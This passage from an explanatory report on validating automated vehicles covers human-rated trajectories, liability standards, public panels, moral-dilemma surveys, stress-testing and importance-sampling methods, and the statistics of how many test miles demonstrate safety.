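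The second ranking reduces the company's liability but accepts a faster impact. A driver who has strayed into the wrong lane might reasonably question the faster crash, while a driver in the correct lane would object to being hit instead, even at a lower speed. Censi and colleagues conclude that national or global regulators, not engineers, should set such priorities after an informed public debate. They are right, though regulators would have a lot to decide. nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

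### Asking people to rate several paths

A team can ask people to judge particular scenes instead of writing down priorities. Waymo did this for a public dataset described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 4,021 segments of real driving, each 20 seconds long. They include roadworks where people in uniform direct traffic, emergency vehicles that block the road, and animals or debris in the lane.

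Such scenes are rare. An automated search selected 6,888 miles from about 6.4 million miles of driving logs, and human reviewers kept about 30% of the selected miles, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

The raters work through each scene in steps:

1. They watch the whole video and mark the moment at which the car has to make an important decision.
2. A computer model generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually picks fewer than 12 to show the raters.
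3. The raters choose three paths that represent different decisions. At least one must be appropriate.
4. They score each path. It starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. If a path has several faults, raters may deduct more.

The best path in each scene scored at least 6, the minimum for a path to count as safe and feasible.

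The dataset's "rater feedback score" then marks a driving model by how closely its planned path matches one of the three. It compares their positions after three seconds and after five. At higher speeds, the planned path may be up to 1 metre to the side or 4 metres ahead or behind at three seconds, and up to 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five. The tolerances are smaller for slower cars. A path within them receives the raters' score, $s$, and a path outside them receives less:

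$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max(d - 1,\; 0)}$$

Here $d$ is the larger of the sideways and lengthways errors, each divided by its tolerance. Suppose a planned path is 1.5 metres to the side of a 10-point path at three seconds but within tolerance at five, and is not close to either of the other two paths. It scores $10 \times 0.1^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, at three seconds and 10 at five, for an average of 6.6. The lowest possible final score is 4.

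The rater score has an important advantage over the usual measure, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded car's path. When passing a stopped bus and waiting behind it are both reasonable, the rater score can give both full marks, while the usual measure penalises whichever the recorded car did not do. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two measures among 19 submitted models.

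However, the point deductions settle some disputes without discussion. In the case of the van beside the solid line, one rater takes 2 points off the path that crosses the line because it is illegal, and 1 off the path that waits because it is inefficient, so waiting scores higher, 9 to 8. Another rater believes the law allows drivers to pass an obstruction and gives crossing 10, so crossing scores higher, 10 to 9. On the same scale, a path whose only fault is a near miss loses no more points than one whose only fault is touching a solid line.

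Xu and colleagues do not report how often raters agreed. Without that figure, a score of 8 could mean that everyone thought the path slightly flawed, or that half thought it perfect and half thought it poor. A test team should have several people rate each path independently and publish the spread as well as the average. A wide spread would also help identify judgement-defying cases.

Because the minimum score is 4, a model that turns right when all three rated paths turn left would get the same score as one that makes a sensible manoeuvre the raters had not chosen. A five-second path is too short for the blocked street, where people disagree about what to do after several minutes, and it cannot include using the horn or calling for help. The recording also does not react to the model, so if the model plans to creep forward, the officer in the video will not raise a hand to stop it.

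Six submissions with detailed reports had scores ranging only from 7.54 to 7.99. The highest-scoring model, Poutine, was trained with the rater score as its reward. This is a legitimate way to teach a model what people prefer, but it makes the score weaker evidence of good judgement, because the model was trained to do well on that particular scoring system. Raters whose judgements were not used in training could provide a fairer check.

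### The reasonable driver

Koopman and the law professor William Widen proposed a legal test in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023). After a crash, a court would ask what an attentive, unimpaired and reasonable human driver would have done to reduce the risk in that situation. If the automated vehicle did worse, its maker would be liable for its driving, as a negligent human driver would be; otherwise, the maker would not be liable.

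This standard can apply to anything that happens on a road, whereas the UN's reference driver covers only a few kinds of event. It also applies to each crash separately, so a company cannot defend a careless manoeuvre by pointing to a good average record.

It works even where drivers have no specific rule to follow. Hogan recalls first encountering a rolling roadblock, in which a police car zigzags slowly across the freeway lanes. Hogan had never heard of the practice but slowed down and stayed behind the car, unlike the Waymo on Interstate 280. A tester can fail the Waymo without a written rule about rolling roadblocks.

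For a test team, though, the standard only predicts what a court might decide later, and different juries may decide differently. It also tends to rule out bad actions without identifying a single good one. A reasonable driver might wait behind the truck or reverse out carefully, but would not drive along the pavement. The team can still list the actions that no reasonable driver would take, fail the car if it takes any of them, and accept the rest.

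A system judged by human standards can also pick up human faults. WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo had been trying to make its cars more "confidently assertive". Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident, had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without quite stopping. Drossler felt torn, not wanting to be stuck behind a robotaxi that stops completely on an empty street.

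Many drivers roll through stop signs, so a model that learns from typical driving, or from raters who drive that way, may learn to do it too. Koopman and Widen's standard partly guards against this because a reasonable driver is a legal ideal rather than an average, so a common habit can still be negligent. Habits that are technically illegal but that many people consider good driving, such as edging over a line to give a cyclist more room, are more difficult.

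Robotaxis and people also have different abilities. A robotaxi can watch every direction at once, so it should sometimes do better than a reasonable human. But it is worse than a human at working out what a stranger's gesture means, so it may need to be more cautious when someone waves it on.

### Expert and public panels

A company can ask a panel to decide disputed cases before its cars encounter them. Traffic police, driving examiners and safety engineers know the law and what a vehicle can physically do, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear to save a passenger two minutes. Members of the public have a better claim to decide that, especially those who face the risk, such as cyclists, wheelchair users and road workers.

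Panellists should choose among the possible actions and give their reasons before they see what the company's car already does. If they see the car's behaviour first, they may simply approve it.

Small panels are unreliable on the questions that divide people most. Suppose 60% of the public would wait behind the truck and 40% would cross the line. A randomly chosen panel of nine would produce a majority for crossing about 27% of the time. With 101 people, the chance falls to about 2%. A company that convened several small panels could keep the verdict it preferred, so it should announce the panel's size and questions in advance and report the vote. A five-to-four vote is evidence that the case is disputed, and recording the majority's choice as the right answer would be misleading.

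A larger panel reduces the effect of chance but does not make the majority right, because most people may accept a danger that falls on a minority. Panels therefore work best within limits that the law already sets, such as a rule that a car may not put a pedestrian in danger to save time.

### Moral-dilemma studies

The best-known study of harmful choices by automated vehicles is the Moral Machine, an online survey. Participants saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in traits such as size, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over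 the old. The strength of these preferences varied between regions.

The case for using such studies in testing is that software that plans a path in an emergency contains some priority among possible victims, even if nobody chose it. Censi and colleagues write that for a self-driving car these dilemmas "are not idle philosophical speculations". Surveys make these priorities explicit and can show a regulator that a ranking acceptable in one country may cause outrage in another. Smaller trade-offs of the same kind arise in ordinary driving. When a car moves over to give a cyclist more room, it gets closer to the oncoming traffic, and the developer has to decide how much risk each party should bear.

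The survey scenes are a poor model for actual tests because participants knew exactly who would die under each option. A real car has uncertain estimates of where everyone will be in two seconds, and it cannot detect a person's occupation. Usually its best action is to brake hard in its own lane. A team that spent its effort on choosing victims would neglect the earlier seconds, when driving more slowly might have avoided the dilemma.

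The form of the question also influenced the answers, because participants had to pick one group. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later found that when people could choose to treat everyone equally, most did so. The original participants were volunteers who found the website, so they were not a representative sample.

Even a representative survey would only show what people prefer, and the law may forbid acting on those preferences. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims by age, sex or other personal features. A pass criterion that favoured saving the younger pedestrian would contradict this principle, even if the criterion were popular.

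On balance, moral-dilemma studies help people who write regulations but provide almost no useful test scenarios. The German principle is easy to test. Engineers can repeat the same crossing with pedestrians who differ in age, skin colour, clothing or wheelchair use, and check how early the car brakes for each. A difference may be justified if it protects people who move less predictably, such as small children. If the car brakes later for some pedestrians because it detects them less reliably, the team has found a fault it can fix without settling any moral dilemma.

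### Claims a test programme can support

No method here can establish that waiting behind the truck is correct. A test programme can support the more modest claims that the car behaves consistently and that the company can defend the policy behind that behaviour.

Engineers can test consistency without an oracle by comparing related runs, which is called metamorphic testing. If the car crosses the line to pass a white van, it should also do so for a blue one in the same position. Waiting three minutes instead of one should not make it less likely to pass, but an oncoming car should. A car that breaks one of these patterns has a fault whichever side of the dispute is right. Tests may well reveal such faults, since Li and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested could succeed in a hard scenario and fail in an easier one.

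The company also needs a policy that it can defend to people who disagree with it, because a car could behave consistently and still roll through every stop sign. For each disputed case, the company should keep a dated record of the options it considered, the relevant law, the ranking or ratings it used, how far people disagreed, and who approved the decision. It should write the record before the car goes into service, so that nobody can invent the reasons after a crash.

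For the blocked lane, such a record might support this claim: "The car waits two minutes, then crosses the line at walking pace if it can see that the oncoming lane is clear. It did so in 196 of 200 test runs. A panel of 101 people supported this policy by 68 to 33." Engineers can investigate the four exceptions, and a regulator can object to the two-minute wait. If the regulator then sets a different limit by law, the team can write an ordinary test for it.

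Companies should report results on disputed cases separately from their overall pass rate. Otherwise, they can raise that rate by choosing whichever criterion the car already meets.

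## Searching for failures that nobody has listed

Hazard lists contain only what someone thought to write down. To find other hazards, engineers run a simulated vehicle through sequences of events that no person specified and record the ones that end in a crash.

The simplest way to search for unlisted failures is random simulation, in which engineers run simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic until something goes wrong. This may take a long time if the vehicle is good. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial planner for self-driving trucks through 2,000 random versions of a cut-in. The runs took 26 hours and produced no collisions. A simple driver model of the kind that academics often test crashed in 40% of its runs.

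Faster search methods steer the simulation towards failures, but they cannot show that none remain. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) contrasts them with formal verification, which can prove that a system never breaks a given rule. Verification has to cover every possible path through a mathematical model and struggles with large systems, which search methods can handle.

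### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because a search can make almost any vehicle crash, for example by having an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment, but engineers learn little from such a crash.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the goal as a single run, $x^*$, the most probable of all those that end in failure:

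$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in F} P(x)$$

Here $x$ is one simulated run, including every disturbance in it, such as a pedestrian speeding up. $P(x)$ is the probability of that run, and $F$ is the set of runs that end in a failure, usually a collision.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The search repeats a loop:

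1. The search software chooses how each pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors in the car's sensor readings are.
2. The simulator applies these choices, lets the car respond and moves forward one step.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of that step and whether the car has hit anyone.
4. A formula turns this into a reward, and the software adjusts its next choices to earn more.

The reward has three parts:

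$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if the run ends without a collision} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian is $d$, and $M$ measures how far a disturbance departs from normal behaviour. A run that ends with the pedestrian 10 metres away receives a penalty of 20,000, and one that ends 2 metres away receives 12,000, so the search moves towards a collision before it has found one. Once it has found several collisions, they differ only in their small penalties for unusual behaviour, and the search settles on the one with the least unusual behaviour.

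Koren and colleagues ran the search from three starting positions. In two of the resulting collisions, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. In the third, the pedestrian crossed almost normally, and the car was at fault because it ignored people until they stepped off the kerb. This collision had a likelihood score of −1.7, against −62 and −52 for the others, so the most likely of the three collisions was also the only one that engineers could fix. Their remedy was to make the car look beyond the kerb.

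The method tends to find crashes that no vehicle could avoid and to find the same crash repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a wider range of failures.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, who tested prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, also developed a version of their search method for comparing two systems. It runs both side by side and looks for likely events in which one fails and the other does not, which makes it suitable for regression testing. For Waymo's August 2025 release, such a search could have looked for scenes in which the old software waited for a school bus and the new software drove on. But the simulator would have needed buses with stop arms, and the engineers would have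 had to count an illegal pass as a failure.

### The search on a commercial truck

With support from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, Warner and colleagues ran a harder test on the truck planner that had passed random testing. Their software added errors to the truck's estimate of where the nearest vehicle was. They compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling. The second method starts with random errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on those, and repeats the process with the model's output.

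| Method | Runs after training | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 (no training) | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Each of the two searches also used 1,000 training runs. The 94.6% measures how well the search had learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck would crash on a road. Most of those collisions followed a similar pattern. The diffusion method found only nine collisions, but they were more likely to occur and more varied. In four of them, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five were planner failures.

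### Importance sampling

A search that looks for crashes cannot by itself say how common they are. Importance sampling can, because it makes dangerous events frequent in simulation and then gives each result a weight that undoes the exaggeration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write the estimate as:

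$$P(A) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(x_i)\,P(A \mid x_i), \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

$P(A)$ is the crash rate, $x_i$ is one simulated trip and $n$ is the number of trips. $P(x)$ is the probability of a trip $x$ in real traffic, and $q(x)$ is its probability in the exaggerated traffic. $P(A \mid x_i)$ is 1 if the trip ended in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another driver makes a dangerous cut-in on one trip in 10,000, and the vehicle crashes in 2% of those cut-ins. The true rate is two crashes per million trips, so random simulation would need about a million trips to produce two. The engineers instead make the cut-in happen on half of all trips. Each trip with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 trips, the vehicle meets 5,000 cut-ins and crashes 100 times, and the estimate is correct:

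$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 0.000002$$

In the same example, a trip without a cut-in has a weight of 0.9999 ÷ 0.5, or about 2. If the vehicle crashes on just one such trip, the estimate jumps from 2 to about 202 crashes per million trips, and the engineers need many more runs to learn whether that crash was a fluke. Importance sampling therefore saves time in measuring the dangers its designers chose to exaggerate, but little or none in measuring others. If the exaggerated traffic can never produce some event that causes crashes, the estimate omits those crashes.

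Subset simulation, which Li and colleagues describe in their review of testing methods, splits a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. If a one-in-a-million crash requires six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened, engineers can estimate each stage's probability from a modest number of runs and multiply the results.

Researchers have also begun to apply importance sampling to rare outputs of AI models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights to make an unwanted output more common, then correct for the change. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion.

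### Dense reinforcement learning

In driving simulations, it is hard to choose which car should drive dangerously and when. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) presents a solution. A neural network identifies moments in the simulated traffic when a crash is possible and sets the probability that the most threatening car makes an adversarial manoeuvre. All the other cars drive as people do in recorded traffic.

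Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task, training traffic to cause as many crashes as possible, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and the few informative ones got lost among the rest. Feng and colleagues' method is called "dense" because it deletes the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in that experiment, and joins up the remaining ones.

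They then counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

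In the track tests, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The natural-traffic figures for these tests are calculations, because nobody ran 25 million track tests for comparison.

On the short highway, the vehicle crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, but after weighting, the two rates agreed. More crashes did not always mean a better test. Under another training scheme, the traffic caused more and more crashes as it learned, yet the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low.

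The study covered moving vehicles and the shape of the road, two of the six layers engineers commonly use to describe a scenario. It left out weather, temporary changes such as roadworks, and road signs and rules.

### Tests of Autoware in 2026

Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposed test for outside assessors to use. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with roundabouts and traffic lights. They estimated one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of average human drivers.

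The researchers gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, so that the drivers would make realistic mistakes. Simulated human traffic then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is limited evidence of realism, because the researchers had adjusted the error rates to reproduce real crash statistics.

The laps exposed three faults that the testers had not looked for:

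- Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout when an entering car encroached slightly. It happened only at particular relative positions, so a fixed scenario would probably have missed it. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.
- When it had right of way, Autoware did not slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path.
- While turning left on green, it stopped in the intersection for a car on the cross street, because its prediction software ignored the other car's red light.

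The last of these was already listed in Autoware's manual as a known limitation. All three involve familiar events, namely a car entering a roundabout, a pushy driver and a car approaching a red light. The search was valuable because it found new ways to fail in foreseeable cases, but a competent team could have named every type of event it found.

### Mining fleet data

Recordings of real traffic can contain events that nobody programmed, but someone has to find them. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said at the CES technology show in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful. According to Tech Brew, Motional built Omnitag for this reason. It uses machine learning instead of manual searching to go through video, audio and lidar (laser scans of the surroundings).

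Rahmani and colleagues note that filtering data as the car drives avoids storing large amounts of dull data, while filtering it later allows slower, more thorough analysis. When the detector that Bolte and colleagues proposed runs on stored video, it returns as many of the strangest scenes as the engineers ask for, and they can train the driving model on those scenes more often.

A filter can also miss relevant objects. Bolte and colleagues' version scores only people, riders and vehicles as relevant, so a mattress in the lane would not count. They also warn that the network that labels objects will assign even an unknown object to one of its known classes. It might label an elephant as a truck, and an engineer searching the records for animals would not find it.

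Motional's figure is a company statement that doesn't define "helpful", and it probably refers to training. The other 99% still matters for testing, because importance sampling requires knowing how often drivers cut in, and only ordinary recordings can provide that rate.

### Generative world models

A generative world model produces new scenes instead of finding recorded ones. It learns from video how a scene changes in response to actions, and can then generate what a vehicle's sensors would show as the vehicle drives. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce lidar as well as camera images. The examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, none of which a fleet could record in useful numbers.

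Engineers can change how the car drives in the model, to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can also rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. The model can convert ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded, which Waymo considers the most realistic option because it starts from a real event.

Other companies and researchers are building similar tools. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) presents generated scenes of tigers and horses on the road. Nvidia offers a world model called Cosmos, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding it or Nvidia's Omniverse simulator to their own tests. Those tests currently give Autoware the exact position of every object, so they cannot reveal failures to detect objects.

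Waymo gives no figures for how realistic its generated scenes are or how many faults they have exposed. One scene it published in February 2026 showed a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. In April, one of its cars slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and kept going. Cars drive more slowly in a cul-de-sac, and although Waymo can generate floods, its engineers may not have tried them on every kind of road.

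Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 200 papers on world models in *From Generation to Simulation* and found that the models still fall short of true simulators. Objects appear or vanish without cause, shapes drift over long sequences, and the same action can have different results at different times. This happens because the models reproduce visual patterns from their training data and do not calculate physics. *HelloWorld* (2026) acknowledges a related gap in its own driving model, which is trained on recorded scenes but in use has to continue from scenes it generated itself.

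Wang and colleagues also found that only 6 of 163 papers presenting such models offered a way to query the state or physical properties of objects while the simulation runs. If testers cannot get the elephant's position from the software, someone has to judge from the images whether the car hit it. Generating an elephant also doesn't show how often one appears in the real world, so engineers cannot weight the case or include it in a crash rate.

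### What a search cannot reach

A search can find only what its simulator or generator can produce. In Koren and colleagues' tests, pedestrians can change speed and direction but cannot fall over. The vehicles in Feng and colleagues' highway tests have 33 possible moves, two lane changes and 31 levels of acceleration, so they cannot lose a wheel. A world model can generate almost anything, including an elephant, but usually only if an engineer thinks to ask for it.

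Most of these searches would have missed the 2023 Cruise crash, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck, because they end too early. Liu and colleagues reset the simulation when the vehicle crashes, and adaptive stress testing stops when it reaches the target failure. The dragging happened after the impact, so neither search would have found it however long it ran. To find it, a team would have had to continue the simulation past the collision and model a person under the car, which means it would have come close to identifying the case before the search began.

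Searches also return failures that could not happen on a road. The simulated drivers may behave in ways no person would, or the vehicle may have had no way to avoid the crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to make the drivers' behaviour more realistic by retrieving real crashes similar to the current scene and using them to guide the drivers from first intention to collision.

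Engineers can check a finding by seeing whether a reference driver would have avoided the crash, repeating it on a track, or slightly changing the details. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away, all 200 runs still ended in a collision, so the failure did not depend on one exact distance. It could still depend on the simulator, and they did not compare their results with real driving.

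Counting failures is misleading when many are near-copies. In one set of scenarios that Li and colleagues examined, only 4 were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them only in objects irrelevant to how the vehicle should drive. Teams should group failures by cause before reporting a total. They should also record the failures they reject as unrealistic, because people are poor judges of what is impossible.

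### Collecting cases or reasoning about them

Some developers doubt that finding more cases is the right goal. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, compares collecting cases to Pokémon, a game in which players try to collect every creature. He told Tech Brew that this approach works badly because vehicles keep meeting new situations. A 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons has seen very little but can reason through something unfamiliar, and Olson argues that a vehicle able to do the same would need far less data.

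The data-labelling company iMerit takes the opposite view, that autonomous vehicles "must be explicitly trained" for obscure events. It labels edge cases for clients, so it has a commercial interest in saying so. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, is closer to Olson. Carlson expects end-to-end AI, in which one trained system handles everything from sensor data to driving, to cope better with situations it has never seen, and cites Alpamayo, Nvidia's new suite of driving models, simulation tools and data. None of the three offered measurements to support these views.

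Some evidence suggests that collecting examples of rare cases works. *M4World* (2026) describes a world model that learned to generate a rare vehicle, a truck hauling trees, from a few clips. Training on the generated scenes substantially improved a detector's ability to find such trucks, without making it noticeably worse at detecting ordinary objects. But the test covered one kind of object and measured detection, not driving decisions. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether realistic generated scenes improve those decisions or serve only as extra training data.

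Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes supports Olson, because fixes based on particular incidents did not cover the next ones.

Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and conclude that testers should not concentrate on rare cases. This is a good reason to test basic skills, but it does not show that rare cases are safe. If 99% of miles were driven in ordinary conditions and 90% of crashes happened in them, there would be about eleven times as many crashes per mile in unusual conditions as in ordinary ones.

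Reasoning can also go wrong, as two of the Autoware tests show. In simulation, Autoware stopped needlessly for a car that had a red light. If it had reasoned that the other driver would stop, it would have correctly kept going. The same reasoning would have been a mistake on the test track, where a virtual car ran a red light and Autoware, which had a green one, braked but still hit it. A good driver watches whether the other car is slowing down, and only tests with drivers who stop and drivers who don't can show whether a system does this.

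Olson's argument is therefore stronger for training than for testing. A system that reasons well may need fewer examples to learn from, but its developers still need unfamiliar cases to test its reasoning, and a case stops being unfamiliar once they have trained the system on it. A company could settle much of the dispute by training two versions of its software, one with its collection of rare events and one without, and testing both on types of event kept out of the collection. If both did equally well, the collection would have taught the software only about the cases in it.

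## Estimating how much testing has not seen

A simulation search can run for months without finding a new failure, yet the vehicle may encounter one in its first week on the road. Engineers therefore use statistics to estimate how much danger their tests have missed. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 calls for statistics-based testing of the risk from unknown scenarios. Importance sampling covers only events that a simulator can produce, so much of the evidence has to come from real roads.

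### The rule of three

The simplest evidence is a distance driven without a crash. Suppose that deaths occur at a constant average rate of $r$ per mile, and that what happens on one mile has no effect on the next. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $e^{-rn}$.

A high rate would probably have produced a death already, so a clean record is evidence against it. By convention, testers rule out every rate that would leave the record clean less than 5% of the time. The limit is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

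$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no event has happened in $n$ miles, the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For a million miles without an event, the upper bound is about three events per million miles.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. A car whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time. It does not mean that a particular car has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew about the car beforehand.

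### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were then having 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, showing that a vehicle's rate was no higher would take 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same answer:

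$$n = \frac{2.996}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover this distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016). Paddock said even 10 million would be too few for statistical conclusions. Ten million miles without a death would only show that the death rate was below about 30 per 100 million miles, which is some 27 times the human rate.

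The human rate has changed little over the decade as a whole. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance to 272 million miles. The latest estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. But the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year (it was 1.05 in the first half of 2025), so 1.10 is the better figure for a whole year.

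The choice of place matters much more than the choice of year. In 2025, the estimated rate ranged from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A company would need about 640 million death-free miles to match Rhode Island's rate and 190 million to match New Mexico's. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to pick a favourable baseline, for example by comparing their own low-risk driving with a human average that includes high-risk conditions.

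Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, with a 78% chance of at least one death in 272 million miles. After one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and the required distance rises to about 430 million miles. A company cannot avoid the extra miles by fixing the fault and leaving the death out of the count. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that under such a policy no failure would ever count.

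Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, testers need to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. RAND calculated that its fleet of a hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far.

In the mailing-list discussion quoted by Chambers (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software researcher Derek Jones calls RAND's calculation "silly" because 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would complete the required distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replies that RAND was asking what a company can show before it puts that many cars on the road. Jones's fleet would supply the evidence only after the public had been exposed to the risk.

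Less serious crashes are more common, so testers can draw conclusions about them sooner. The website Driverless Future applied RAND's method to older national crash figures.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Death (2025 rate) | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Crash with an injury or death | 56 | 5.4 million |
| Any crash reported to police | 201 | 1.5 million |

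A low injury rate does not prove a low death rate. Many road deaths involve speeding or drunk drivers, and software that rarely has minor crashes may still occasionally make a mistake that kills someone.

### Why the shape of the tail matters

The rule of three assumes the car does not change, but developers fix faults as test vehicles encounter them. How much safer these fixes make the car depends on how many kinds of surprise remain and how rare each is. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. The mileages here are Koopman's divided by 1,000.

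In each of two hypothetical worlds, a car meets one dangerous surprise per 1,000 miles. In the first, the surprises come from 100 types of hazard, each occurring once per 100,000 miles. In the second, they come from 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In both, a test team drives a million miles and permanently fixes each type the first time it appears.

If type $i$ occurs $r_i$ times per mile, the probability that it has not appeared after $N$ miles is $e^{-r_i N}$. Multiplying this by the type's own rate and adding up all the types gives the expected rate of surprises that the team has never seen:

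$$U(N) = \sum_i r_i\, e^{-r_i N}$$

With 100 common types, the result after a million miles is:

$$100 \times 0.00001 \times e^{-10} \approx 4.5 \text{ per 100 million miles}$$

With 100,000 rare types, it is:

$$100{,}000 \times 0.00000001 \times e^{-0.01} \approx 0.00099 \text{ per mile}$$

The second rate has fallen by only 1%, from one surprise per 1,000 miles to one per 1,010.

| | 100 common types | 100,000 rare types |
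|---|---|---|
| Surprises in the first million miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types found and fixed | 100 | About 995 |
| Rate of unseen types afterwards | One per 22 million miles | One per 1,010 miles |

The team in the second world fixes ten times as many faults, but its car ends up hardly any safer. The number of edge cases a company has fixed is therefore a poor measure of its progress. The sizes of the four SOTIF areas have the same limitation. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes that they represent the number of scenarios and not the risk those scenarios pose, so a team can move a thousand scenarios out of area 3 while nearly all of that area's risk remains.

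Real roads probably have both kinds of hazard, which makes early gains a misleading guide to later ones. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 common types and half from 50,000 rare ones. After 300,000 miles of testing and fixing, the rate of unseen surprises has almost halved, to one per 1,900 miles. The next 700,000 miles reduce it only to one per 2,020 miles, and after ten million miles it is still about one per 2,200.

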